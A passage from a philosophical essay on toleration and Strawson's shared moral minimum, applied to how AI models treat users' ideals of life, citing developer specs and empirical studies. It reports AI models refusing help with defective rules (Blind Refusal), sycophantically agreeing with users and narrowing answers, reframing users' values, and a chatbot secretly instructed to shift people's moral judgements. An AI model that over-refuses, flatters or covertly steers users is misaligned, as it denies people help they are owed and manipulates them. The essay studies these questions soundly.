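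Rawls's reply is also demanding for believers who do meet that definition. If Ruth thinks that the theatre endangers souls, that is for her the most important fact about it, but she may not base a law on it. Rawls accepted that some ways of life would decline even in a just society, and agreed with Berlin that no social world has room for every value. He tried to justify the basic institutions in a neutral way, but did not try to make their effects on every religion neutral. This answers much of Mitchell's objection for moderate believers, but very little of it for Ruth.

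### Peace between opponents

People can also tolerate each other simply to avoid a fight. In *Toleration, a Political or Moral Question?*, the philosopher Bernard Williams observed that practices of toleration undoubtedly exist. Seventeenth-century Holland, for example, treated religious minorities more tolerantly than Spain did. But he found the *attitude* of toleration so puzzling that he wondered whether it is possible at all, and suggested that the practices may have to rest on something else.

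Toleration is puzzling because we tolerate only what we object to. Devlin made the same point when he wrote that by "tolerate" he did not mean "approve". If Ruth thinks that the theatre ruins people, it is hard to see why she should think it good to leave the theatre alone. Strawson's lover of variety doesn't have this problem. He likes having both churches and theatres, so he has little to tolerate except attempts to abolish one or the other. Toleration is needed mainly from people like Ruth, and the argument from variety gives them no reason to tolerate what they object to.

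The desire for peace does reach her, up to a point. Suppose that she values victory over the theatregoers at 10, defeat at 0 and a lasting truce at 4, and that a struggle would cost her 3 whoever won. If her chance of winning is p, fighting is worth 10p − 3 on average. She does better with the truce when

10p − 3 < 4, which means p < 0.7.

A weak or even fairly strong church will therefore keep the peace. But if it grows until its chance of winning is 80%, fighting becomes worth 5 and Ruth no longer has a reason to keep the truce. The result also depends on how much she values victory. If saving souls makes victory worth 100, she should fight whenever her chance of winning is above 7%.

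In 1598, after more than thirty years of civil war, the Edict of Nantes gave French Protestants freedom of conscience, limited rights of worship and permission to hold fortified towns. The Protestants lost their military power in the 1620s, and Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685. Rawls had agreements of this kind in mind when he insisted that an overlapping consensus must be more than a truce.

Still, a truce can turn into something better. Rawls thought that people who first accept a constitution out of weariness may come to value it. The 1961 paper helps explain how, since Strawson believed that few people can sustain the hypocrisy of treating moral demands purely as a convenience. If Ruth and the theatregoers live side by side for thirty years, lend each other tools and expect honest dealing, most of them will probably come to feel that they owe each other something. But that sense of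 obligation may not extend to keeping the theatre open.

### Reasons for people who don't love variety

Someone without Strawson's sympathies may also find reasons for tolerance in their own ideal. Devlin listed among his opponents the deeply religious person who thinks that reforming sinners is spiritual work and that the criminal law often hinders it. John Locke argued in his *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) that force can make people attend a church but can't make them believe. If Ruth thinks that God cares about sincere belief, she has reason to worry that closing the theatres may fill her church with people who are only pretending. This is a better argument to put to her than any about the richness of the human scene, though she may reply that she wants to protect children who have never seen a play, not to convert the present audience.

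Reciprocity gives Ruth another, weaker reason to tolerate theatregoing. She wants other people to let her worship in peace. If her ground is that nobody should interfere with another person's conscience, she has to acknowledge the same claim from people whose consciences allow them to go to the theatre. But her ground may instead be that her religion is true, which doesn't support their claim. Strawson's idea of justice requires her to accept only some claims in return for her own, and she could satisfy it by paying her debts and rescuing theatregoers from fires.

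Strawson's distinction can also remove a reason for intolerance. Devlin feared that a society without fundamental agreement about good and evil would disintegrate, and many people who want to impose their ideal have a similar fear. If Strawson was right, Ruth can get honesty, help and safety from neighbours who think her religion is nonsense. This should reassure her if she wants to close the theatres because she is worried about public order, but it won't change her mind if she is worried about people's souls.

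## Should an AI system hold people only to a shared minimum?

If Ruth's party won the election, it could close the theatres. An AI model can't do that, but if her neighbour asked one for help with a play, it could refuse, or help while hinting at the dangers of the stage. How models respond to such requests matters because so many people use them. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) puts the number who use standalone AI systems at more than a billion a month.

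One proposal is that a model should hold people only to a shared minimum and leave ideals of life to them. The minimum could be the universal core (some reciprocity, mutual aid, honesty and restraint from injury) or the more detailed common morality where the user lives. "Hold people to" is also ambiguous, and the proposal is much more plausible on some meanings than on others.

### Refusing, warning, criticising and steering

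Suppose a man asks a model to help him give most of his savings to a temple. Someone might describe any of these responses as enforcing a norm:

- **Refusing.** The model won't draft the letter to his bank.
- **Warning.** It drafts the letter but points out that he probably can't get the money back.
- **Criticising.** It tells him that a man of his age ought to be more responsible.
- **Steering.** It drafts the letter, but only after four enthusiastic paragraphs about pension funds.

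Refusal is the most obvious use of power, but the man can still write the letter himself. It is a greater obstacle if every model refuses for the same reason. A warning leaves the decision to him, and he may be glad of it, since no one's ideal depends on misunderstanding the terms of a gift. Criticism passes judgement on him, so it comes closest to the demands that Strawson tied to resentment and indignation. Steering is the hardest to notice, because the man may end up with a pension and believe that it was his own idea.

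An AI system can reasonably warn people about things far beyond any shared minimum. It might mention, for example, that silence is hard on people who love conversation. It needs a stronger justification to refuse or criticize. Hidden steering is hard to justify at all, because it works by keeping the person from seeing what is going on.

Any answer has to put something first, though, so not every influence is steering. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, explains why developers can't prevent steering by training a model never to change anyone's mind. If they adjusted a model until people's voting intentions were the same before and after a conversation, it might hide good arguments, or even lie, to keep opinions from changing. Anyone who complains of steering therefore has to identify something wrong in the method, such as leaving out an important fact.

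### What the developers have written

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* in training its AI model, Claude, and describes the document as the final authority on its vision for Claude. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic wants Claude to hold very strongly to basic norms that most people share, such as opposition to murder, lying and exploitation, and support for fairness, helping others and keeping commitments. These norms are close to Strawson's universal core.

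Where reasonable people disagree because their values differ, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information and generally not to volunteer an opinion, though it should speak plainly when the evidence is clear. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect choices that Claude would not make. If a legal activity endangers only the person who chooses it, Claude should generally favour that person's autonomy. Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of reducing the world's diversity, which Strawson's lover of variety would welcome.

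OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), it now rests on five values: doing what people really intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. Users and developers can change most of the rules, which are defaults, and OpenAI keeps firm limits only where people need protection. The model can take a side when someone asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant social and professional norms, so the model is expected to follow something like local common morality.

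*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on users' own choices that warns against two opposite mistakes. One is following instructions only literally, which isn't much use in situations the user didn't foresee. The other is privately deciding what someone "really" wants, in which case the model is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but it should not act as if they had already changed their mind because it predicts they will. An earlier version of the spec, summarised in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, already told models to avoid steering users with an agenda.

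Both companies therefore give their models a lot of room to warn users but very little to steer them. They differ more in approach. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. In Strawson's terms, a description of good character is an ideal, but holding a model to an ideal doesn't mean holding its users to it. A vegetarian waiter can serve steak, though he may be a little quicker to recommend a meatless dish, and a model's ideal may similarly influence what it suggests.

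Both approaches still require judgement. "Relevant social norms" doesn't specify whose norms are relevant when a user and the user's neighbours disagree. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so they don't help the model or the reader with difficult cases.

### Where would the floor come from?

Four recent papers bear on whether a model should keep to a shared minimum and where it could find one. None of them mentions Strawson, so the comparisons with him below are inferences.

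Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want a fixed minimum with pluralism beyond it. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and they think this passes people's faults on to the models. Most people say they want an honest assistant, but during a conversation they reward one that agrees with them, so the model learns to flatter. Kazeev and Phan argue that training on the preferences of more cultures wouldn't solve this, because a preference shared by a whole society can still do it great damage.

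Their shared minimum consists of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The goal is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem. The other three constrain how a model may pursue that goal, and a good result doesn't justify violating them. A model may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. It also may not exaggerate a treatment's benefits, even to persuade a patient to keep taking it. Beyond this minimum, users choose their own goals. For instance, they decide whether advice about education should aim at high earnings or something else.

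This is a different kind of minimum from Strawson's. The universal core covers how people treat each other, whereas accuracy and honesty in Kazeev and Phan's sense mostly cover what the model itself asserts. A model could be completely honest with a user while helping them plan a deception. Lawfulness does limit what users can get help with, but laws differ from place to place. Kazeev and Phan reply that by lawfulness they mean the rule of law, under which rules apply predictably to everyone, not the content of every statute.

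Kazeev and Phan's example of bribery shows how far their minimum can depart from what people share. In some places most people regard a small payment to an official as an ordinary way of getting things done. A model that followed local custom would help them pay, but Kazeev and Phan want models to refuse. They are probably right, since bribery harms other people. But then their minimum is one they have chosen for good reasons, not one that everybody already accepts. They admit that it excludes a vast array of actual human preferences.

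Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, give reasons to doubt that a developer could find a shared minimum by studying which norms people enforce. They argue that what a community finds appropriate depends on roles and settings, is often arbitrary and changes over time. For example, an assistant for writing fantasy games can discuss violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten. Leibo and colleagues count behaviour as a norm when a widespread, conventional pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it. This definition covers both the rule against hitting people and the rule about how close to stand in conversation, and it doesn't mark either as part of a universal core.

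If people reacted differently to breaches of the shared minimum than to other wrongs, a developer could use those reactions to identify the minimum. But Fessler and colleagues found that local circumstances affect judgements of serious wrongs too.

Strawson's argument for the core still holds despite this, because he based it on what people need, not on their reactions. But the core is very general, and a model needs much more than the rule that people shouldn't injure each other to help with a funeral speech in Naples.

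Leibo and colleagues also suspect that trying to align AI with a society's underlying goals could do more harm than good. They think people don't share such goals, and that societies hold together because they have ways of settling conflicts. Building such goals into a machine may therefore impose one group's values on the others. This view resembles Strawson's claim that people with incompatible ideals can share a morality, and it counts in favour of keeping the shared minimum small.

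### What should a model do above the floor?

A shared minimum limits what a model does but gives it no guidance on how to help. Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, compare AI safety research to twentieth-century psychology, which for decades studied illness much more than health. They picture a model's possible behaviour as a landscape in which safety rules are hills that keep the model out of dangerous valleys. With only these hills, the model wanders on a wide plain where its answers are merely not unsafe. They want to add good valleys, where the model would settle into actively supporting human flourishing.

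They recognise that this could turn into paternalism, so they distinguish guidance the user has consented to from "technocratic imposition". If a piano student asks a model to nag her whenever she skips her practice, the nagging is guidance she has consented to, but if she hasn't asked, it imposes somebody else's idea of a good life on her. They think users should also be able to choose a model that simply follows instructions.

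Guidance that people consent to fits well with a shared minimum, because a model can help someone live by an ideal without requiring it of anyone. It also suits Strawson's lover of variety, who wants people to live out many ideals, not just to be allowed to.

It is hard to support flourishing without favouring some ideals. Researchers commonly measure flourishing by health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. A hermit who fasts and never sees his family would score badly on at least two of these, but he might see that as progress towards his ideal. Laukkonen and colleagues reply that flourishing varies between cultures and individuals. But the more it varies, the less a developer can use it to decide what to train for.

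Strawson's observation that one person's ideals change from day to day raises a harder problem. Someone who wants to command armies after reading a biography of Napoleon on Monday may want silence after visiting a monastery on Tuesday. Unlike the piano student, this person has not said which wish should take priority, so a model that remembers Monday's conversation and holds them to it on Tuesday favors Monday's ideal over Tuesday's.

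A model also has to distinguish a user's ideal from a rule that binds other people. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) separate values, which are what people care about, from norms, which are shared rules or expectations. This is roughly Strawson's distinction. They point out that a list of someone's preferences doesn't show which come from values and which from norms. A woman who puts her career before her relationships has the same list whether she is ambitious or her family is pressing her. They want models to represent the reasons behind a preference too, for example that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. They say this work is still mostly theoretical.

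A model may be unable to treat all ideals alike. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that it can't treat all political views alike. They argue that neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility, that the moderate view between two sides is itself a political position, and that doing nothing tends to help the stronger side. Mitchell had raised much the same objection to liberals.

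Fisher and colleagues conclude that neutrality is a matter of degree and that developers should try to approximate it. They describe four ways to do this in a single answer, each with a cost:

- A model can refuse the question. But a member of a minority who asks about their legal rights may then never learn them.
- It can avoid the question by giving related information. But if someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, an answer that gives the current share may seem to endorse it.
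- It can present every reasonable view. That makes answers long and can make a weak view look as credible as a strong one.
- It can label its answer as biased, which is honest but doesn't remove the bias.

Here the model refuses in order to stay out of a dispute, not to enforce a norm. But someone who asks about becoming a monk and is told that the model doesn't discuss religion may take the refusal as disapproval.

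Stray proposes measuring neutrality by what he calls maximum equal approval. Researchers would ask people on each side of a dispute whether an answer fairly includes their view among others. Among the answers that all sides approve of equally, the best is the one with the highest approval. Suppose 80% of religious people and 20% of secular people approve of one answer about monastic life, 55% of each group approve of a second, and 30% of each approve of a third. The second answer is best. This seems a good test of whether a model describes an ideal fairly, though somebody still has to decide which sides to ask. It doesn't determine which requests a model should refuse.

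### Four requests

The following cases show how much the two kinds of minimum can settle.

| Request | Under the universal core | Under local common morality | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help entering a monastery | No objection, unless somebody depends on the user | Debts and family duties come first | Whether the life is worth living |
| Help deceiving a business partner | Wrong | Custom settles which silences count as deception | Very little |
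| Advice on an open marriage | The spouses must be honest with each other | Accepted in some places, forbidden in others | Whether it would suit the couple |
| Help imposing religious rules on flatmates | No lies or threats | Law and custom settle who may make rules for the flat | What to do where there is no custom |

A woman of thirty wants to become a nun. If nobody has a claim on her to stay, neither kind of minimum determines what she should do, and the model should help her, which includes telling her what to expect. In the Catholic Church, a novice normally trains for at least a year and then lives under temporary vows for at least three more before she can take lifelong vows. Under canon law, superiors also must not admit people with debts they can't repay, so the convent has its own safeguard against people who use an ideal to escape an obligation.

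If the woman who wants to become a nun has a four-year-old son, the shared minimum entitles him to her help, and local law and custom largely settle what she must provide. The model should therefore mention her son, but it has no similar reason to raise arguments against God's existence. A developer could check for steering by comparing the model's answer to her with its answer to someone who wants to start a company. If the model gives the founder a business plan but refers the woman to a therapist, it is favouring one ideal of life over another.

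A man asks an AI model for a monthly report that hides the loss of the firm's biggest customer, so that his business partner will invest another €50,000. He relies on his partner to give true figures but exempts himself, much like the hypocrite who borrowed his neighbours' ladders. The shared minimum is enough to justify refusing. The model can still offer to help him break the news.

In borderline cases, whether conduct falls below the shared minimum depends partly on custom. A seller who keeps quiet about the lowest price he would accept isn't deceiving anyone, because buyers expect him to. A model that refused to help people bargain would be holding them to an ideal of complete candour, which goes well beyond the shared minimum.

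A husband and wife both want an open marriage and ask how other couples arrange one. The shared minimum requires them to be honest with each other and not to use force. If instead the wife doesn't know that the marriage is open, the husband's request is much like the one about the business partner.

Many communities demand more than this. In Saudi Arabia, for example, sex outside marriage is a crime whatever the spouses have agreed. A model that enforced local common morality would help a couple in Amsterdam and refuse the same couple in Riyadh. It seems better for the model to treat local morality as information and to warn the couple in Riyadh clearly about the law and their families' likely reaction. If both spouses agree, it is hard to say whom a refusal would protect. Mitchell could reply that couples with an ideal of lifelong marriage need support from public opinion, but this couple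 does not owe them its fidelity. Kazeev and Phan's constraint of lawfulness mainly forbids helping people to corrupt or evade the law, and explaining the law does neither.

A devout tenant lives with three people who don't share his religion, and he wants rules against pork, alcohol and overnight guests. His case is a smaller version of Ruth's campaign against the theatres. The model can help him write a proposal for the four of them to discuss, as it would help with a cleaning rota. If he instead wants a notice falsely warning that the landlord will evict anyone who brings in beer, the shared minimum is enough to rule it out.

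The core doesn't settle the matter if he holds the lease and the others rent their rooms from him. Justice, in Strawson's sense, requires him to accept some claims from them, but he could do that just by keeping the boiler working. Whether he may also forbid guests depends on local tenancy laws and customs, so the model needs information about where they live. These local rules are a better reason for the model to refuse than the rules in Riyadh were, because they protect the people he wants to control.

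If all four tenants have equal leases and no custom covers bacon, neither kind of minimum settles the question. The model could then apply Gaus's test and suggest rules that each tenant would prefer to having no rule. A rule requiring a separate pan and fridge shelf might pass, but a complete ban on pork probably wouldn't.

### Who is making the demand?

The man who wanted to deceive his partner may reply that a machine has no right to hold him to anything. In Strawson's account, a moral demand comes from a group whose members have claims on one another, and the man and the model don't belong to such a group together. The model's rules come from a company. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, while developers and users direct the models within those boundaries. This is much like the gap Strawson noticed between the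 people who enforce a rule and the people who live under it.

One might answer that the model could become a member of the community. Leibo and colleagues observe that an AI's membership depends partly on whether people recognise it as a member. But recognition wouldn't be enough for Strawson, because members of a moral community generally acknowledge each other's claims. A model can produce all the right words about other people's claims, as the hypocrite did, but whether it could ever do more is disputed. The case for refusing shouldn't depend on settling that dispute.

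A better reply is that the model needn't make any demand of its own, because the user already owes his business partner honesty. A locksmith who arrived from abroad yesterday can refuse to open a stranger's door for a burglar. She doesn't have to belong to the community, because the claim she is respecting is the householder's. The people who decide what a model will help with are in the same position.

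This reply also limits what companies may refuse, because it justifies a refusal only when somebody has a claim against the user, either under the universal core or under a common morality that really binds the user. Nobody has a claim that the childless woman should stay out of the convent, so refusing to help her would express only the company's taste. A company may have other reasons for refusing a request, such as the risk of a lawsuit, but those are business reasons, and it shouldn't present them as moral ones.

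The reply gives less support to criticism. A model can tell the user that his partner would have good reason to feel cheated. But if it tells him "we don't treat people like that", it is unclear who "we" refers to.

The locksmith comparison makes the companies look better than they should in one respect. She decides about one door, but a developer decides what counts as deception for millions of people, who have little say in it. Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude and says some of the topics may interest human readers less. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that this assumption is "neither obvious nor explained", because the topics affect people directly. He adds that if Anthropic thinks the public can't follow the document, it should have written a version they can.

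OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the new Spec, and Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Spec a living document that changes as the company collects feedback. The public can comment but not vote, which is still more say than the workers on the olive estate had. Laukkonen and colleagues would go further and have many legitimate centres of oversight, with communities adapting models to their own needs. That would bring the rules closer to the people who live under them. But it would also let Ruth's church order a model that never mentions the theatre, and a teenager in the congregation who wanted to act would need access to a different one.

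## Do current AI systems leave ideals of life to the user?

Ruth's church could order a model that never mentions the theatre, but most people use ordinary models from a few large companies. Researchers have begun to measure how much room these models leave for different views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) gives three definitions that much of this work uses. Suppose a teenager in the congregation asks a model whether to become an actor.

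- Under *Overton pluralism*, the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It might give the case for drama school, for a steady job with amateur acting at weekends, and for staying away from the stage. (The "Overton window" is the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.)
- Under *steerable pluralism*, the model faithfully takes up whatever outlook the user asks for, so the teenager could have it reason as the church would, or as an actor would.
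- Under *distributional pluralism*, the model's answers match the spread of opinion in some population. If 30% of people would say "go", so would 30% of its answers.

Steerable pluralism comes closest to leaving ideals of life to users who already have one, because the model helps them pursue it. Users who are still undecided can't tell the model which ideal to follow, so they first need Overton pluralism, in which the model presents the range of reasonable answers. Distributional pluralism does least for the individual, who gets one answer drawn at random, with popular ideals more likely to be drawn.

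Steering has limits in practice. *POW* (2025), an audit of the political positions that models will argue for, found that most models were unwilling or unable to argue for authoritarian views, or for views that combine free markets with social liberalism. Most would argue for left-liberal positions, including fairly extreme ones. Political positions aren't ideals of life, but someone like Alf, who admires enterprise, might get a weaker statement of his outlook than Betty gets of hers.

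### How many views does an answer cover?

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 60 questions about politics, work, religion and family. Each of 1,208 Americans wrote their own view on three questions, rated how well each model's answer represented it, and voted on other people's statements. The researchers used the votes to group people by viewpoint. A model counted as covering a viewpoint if that group rated its answer at least 4 out of 5 on average, and the model's score was the share of viewpoints it covered.

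The models scored 0.39 on average. Covering one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.169, which implies about six viewpoints per question. The models therefore covered a little over two. Even the best answers from all eight models together scored only 0.687.

These scores probably make the models look worse than they are. When the researchers weighted viewpoints by how many people held them, seven of the eight models scored lower than they would have by satisfying only the largest group on each question. The researchers suggest this may be because people who share a view disagree about whether an answer represents it. A low score can therefore mean that a model left a view out or that it put the view badly. The models, which include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, are also old by now.

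An answer can be neutral without being pluralistic. For example, a model can avoid offending anyone by recommending balance in all things, but that advice represents neither the hermit's ideal of life nor the general's. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with less political slant tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41), but this is weak evidence because they compared only seven models.

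A model could also raise its coverage by listing views that hardly anybody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of the views a model lists that people support. If people hold five views and a model lists ten, including four of those five, its coverage is 4/5 but its validity is 4/10. Both figures depend on who drew up the list of views people hold.

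*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with the range of claims in natural online discussions. It finds that the answers also cover less of that range once a user reveals what they believe, and it attributes this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Sometimes the user wants a narrower answer, as when a vegetarian asks what to cook. But a Methodist who asks whether to remain one needs to hear the reasons for leaving too.

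### Do different models give the same answers?

Someone who dislikes one model's picture of life can try another, but this helps only if the models differ. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended prompts, such as requests for slogans and metaphors, and collected 50 answers per prompt from each. They measured similarity with embeddings, which represent texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

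Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these figures lack a proper comparison. Two answers to the same prompt will resemble each other even if they express different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs passed Jiang and colleagues' 0.8 threshold. The original answers passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. In a fresh sample of 750 answers, 80.5% used the river. But neither team collected answers from people, who might well say "river" too. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, so users can reduce the similarity themselves.

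A metaphor about time isn't advice about how to live, but if models' advice is similarly uniform, it could reduce variety overall even while it widens each person's choices. Suppose 100 school-leavers in a town each get two career suggestions from an aunt, and the aunts suggest forty different careers between them. If a model replaces the aunts and suggests the same ten careers to everyone, each school-leaver has ten options instead of two, but the number of careers suggested across the town falls from forty to ten. The model does better than the aunts on Overton pluralism, but Strawson's lover of variety would still prefer the aunts' advice.

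### How Claude responds to users' values

*Values in the Wild*, an Anthropic study by Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), started with 700,000 real conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers called for judgement more than facts. Claude models then labelled the values that the user and Claude each expressed, and how Claude responded to the user's values.

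Claude supported the user's values in about 43% of these conversations and resisted them in 5.4%, strongly in 3.0%. In roughly a third, the user expressed no values. Strong resistance was most common when users favoured "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism", often while trying to get harmful or explicit material. This looks much like Strawson's division, since Claude resisted mainly on moral matters.

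In another 6.6% of the conversations, Claude reframed the user's values, acknowledging a concern but directing the user towards a different way of seeing it. This was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships, where users cared about values such as self-improvement or physical attractiveness and Claude answered with values such as emotional validation. In relationship advice, one of Claude's most characteristic values was "healthy boundaries". That is good advice for many people, but it belongs to a particular ideal of life, and someone whose ideal is selfless service may not want boundaries.

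A label like "healthy boundaries" doesn't show whether Claude mentioned the idea once or kept pressing it, so the study can't distinguish warning users from steering them. Claude models also did the labelling, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge may bias the results.

### Refusing to help people get round rules

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that models resist rule-breaking whether or not the rule deserves respect. On his account, developers train models to obey rules, and this training also leads the models to insist on obedience from the users they are supposed to help.

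The evidence comes from *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), which used a model to write 1,290 requests for help in evading a rule. Some of the rules were fair and served as controls. In the other cases the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, somebody was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. In one request, the user was a journalist under authoritarian censorship. The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.

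The models gave usable help in 24.6% of cases where the rule was defective and had lost its claim to obedience, against 4.2% where the rule was fair. Sympathy and a suggestion to see a lawyer did not count as help. GPT-5.4 models helped with roughly one in ten defective rules. Grok 4 helped with 58% of them but also with a third of the fair ones, so it was more permissive but not much better at telling the two apart. Claude and Gemini were best at this. Models often discussed what was wrong with a rule and then declined to help.

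A model that treats every rule as binding ignores Strawson's condition that a system of moral demands must also serve the people under it. Suppose a field hand on the first version of the olive estate asks the model how to get past the dogs. Nobody on the estate owes him anything, so the rule that he must stay gives the model no moral reason to refuse. Refusing would help the owners keep him there.

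Strawson's condition covers fewer cases than Pattison and colleagues' list because it applies to whole systems, not single rules. A tenant whose landlord unfairly bans children may still benefit from tenancy law in general. Someone who needs an exception to a sensible rule is under a real moral demand, though something more important outweighs it. A model would need a further reason to help these people, such as Gaus's requirement that everyone under a rule be able to accept it.

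The headline figure also overstates the problem. Lazar writes that the cases involved no prospect of harm if the model helped, but the study's own check flagged 57.4% of the defective-rule cases as needing inherently dangerous knowledge, such as how to breach security. The models still refused 59.6% of the remaining cases, which is the better figure to use. The researchers made the injustice in each story obvious. A model in actual use gets only the tenant's side and can't ask the landlord, so some caution is excusable. OpenAI has rewritten its Model Spec since the study, and its newer models may behave differently.

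Applying a moral demand soundly also means treating like cases alike. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model had to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who had already turned it down because of the cost. They worded each situation in five ways without changing any morally relevant fact. In the worst case, the wording alone changed how often a model made a given choice by 99 percentage points, and no model was consistent across all three jobs.

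Three jobs are too few to support their suggestion that such agents can't be meaningfully aligned. Lazar reports much better results on a different skill. Models were good at picking out the morally relevant facts in a written case, even among distractions. The findings are compatible, since a model can recognise that the customer is vulnerable without reliably acting on it. But the customer's protection shouldn't depend on how the instructions are phrased.

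### Does AI advice change how people live?

Users can also leave their ideals to the AI system. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025 for signs that a user might form false beliefs, leave value judgements to the model, or let it make decisions that ought to express the user's own values. Severe signs of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe signs of at least one kind. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later regretted it, with remarks like "it wasn't me". Users still rated conversations with these signs more favourably than average.

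Sharma and colleagues call what they measured a *potential* for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. They detected no case in which a user's value judgements had actually become distorted, though they warn that such cases could easily be missed. By "distorted" they mean untrue to the person's own values, a standard that is hard to apply to someone who is drawn to conflicting ideals at different times.

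In an experiment reported in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 Americans wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend anything, while the others read a fixed text written by AI. Those who had talked to a model put more weight on personal goals, especially success and power, relative to their concern for others. The shift was moderate (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) and had almost disappeared by the next task. So a model can move people slightly towards some ideals without arguing for any.

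Deliberate persuasion seems to last longer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong talk briefly with a chatbot about wrongs such as a manager promoting a relative. The chatbot had secret instructions to make harsh judges more lenient and lenient judges harsher. Among the 47 who came back two weeks later, average ratings of the acts they had judged harshly had fallen from 7.5 to 6.8 on a nine-point scale. Neutral chats did not change people's ratings. The researchers report checks that rule out another explanation, that extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway. The experiment tested judgements of particular acts, so it is better evidence about moral demands than about ideals.

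Advice made little difference when money was at stake. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how much of a possible £97 prize they would give to a malaria charity. The average was £25.80 after a chat with ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 after a chat with another person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. When asked directly how to split the money, the model allocated all £97 to the charity every time. It did not press that answer on people in conversation, where the sums it named averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers'. But it endorsed what people were already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and an adviser who nearly always agrees doesn't help people discover a different ideal.

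*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people said they had followed AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. But none of these studies shows whether AI advice narrows the lives people choose. Researchers would have to follow people with and without such advice for years and compare how varied their jobs, marriages and religious lives became. Comparing averages would not be enough, because a group's average can stay the same while its members become more alike.

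They would also need to know who would otherwise have given the advice, because parents, priests and careers teachers have always narrowed people's lives too. If the teenager in Ruth's congregation knows only adults who believe the theatre is sinful, even a very conventional model's advice may be the first to mention drama school.
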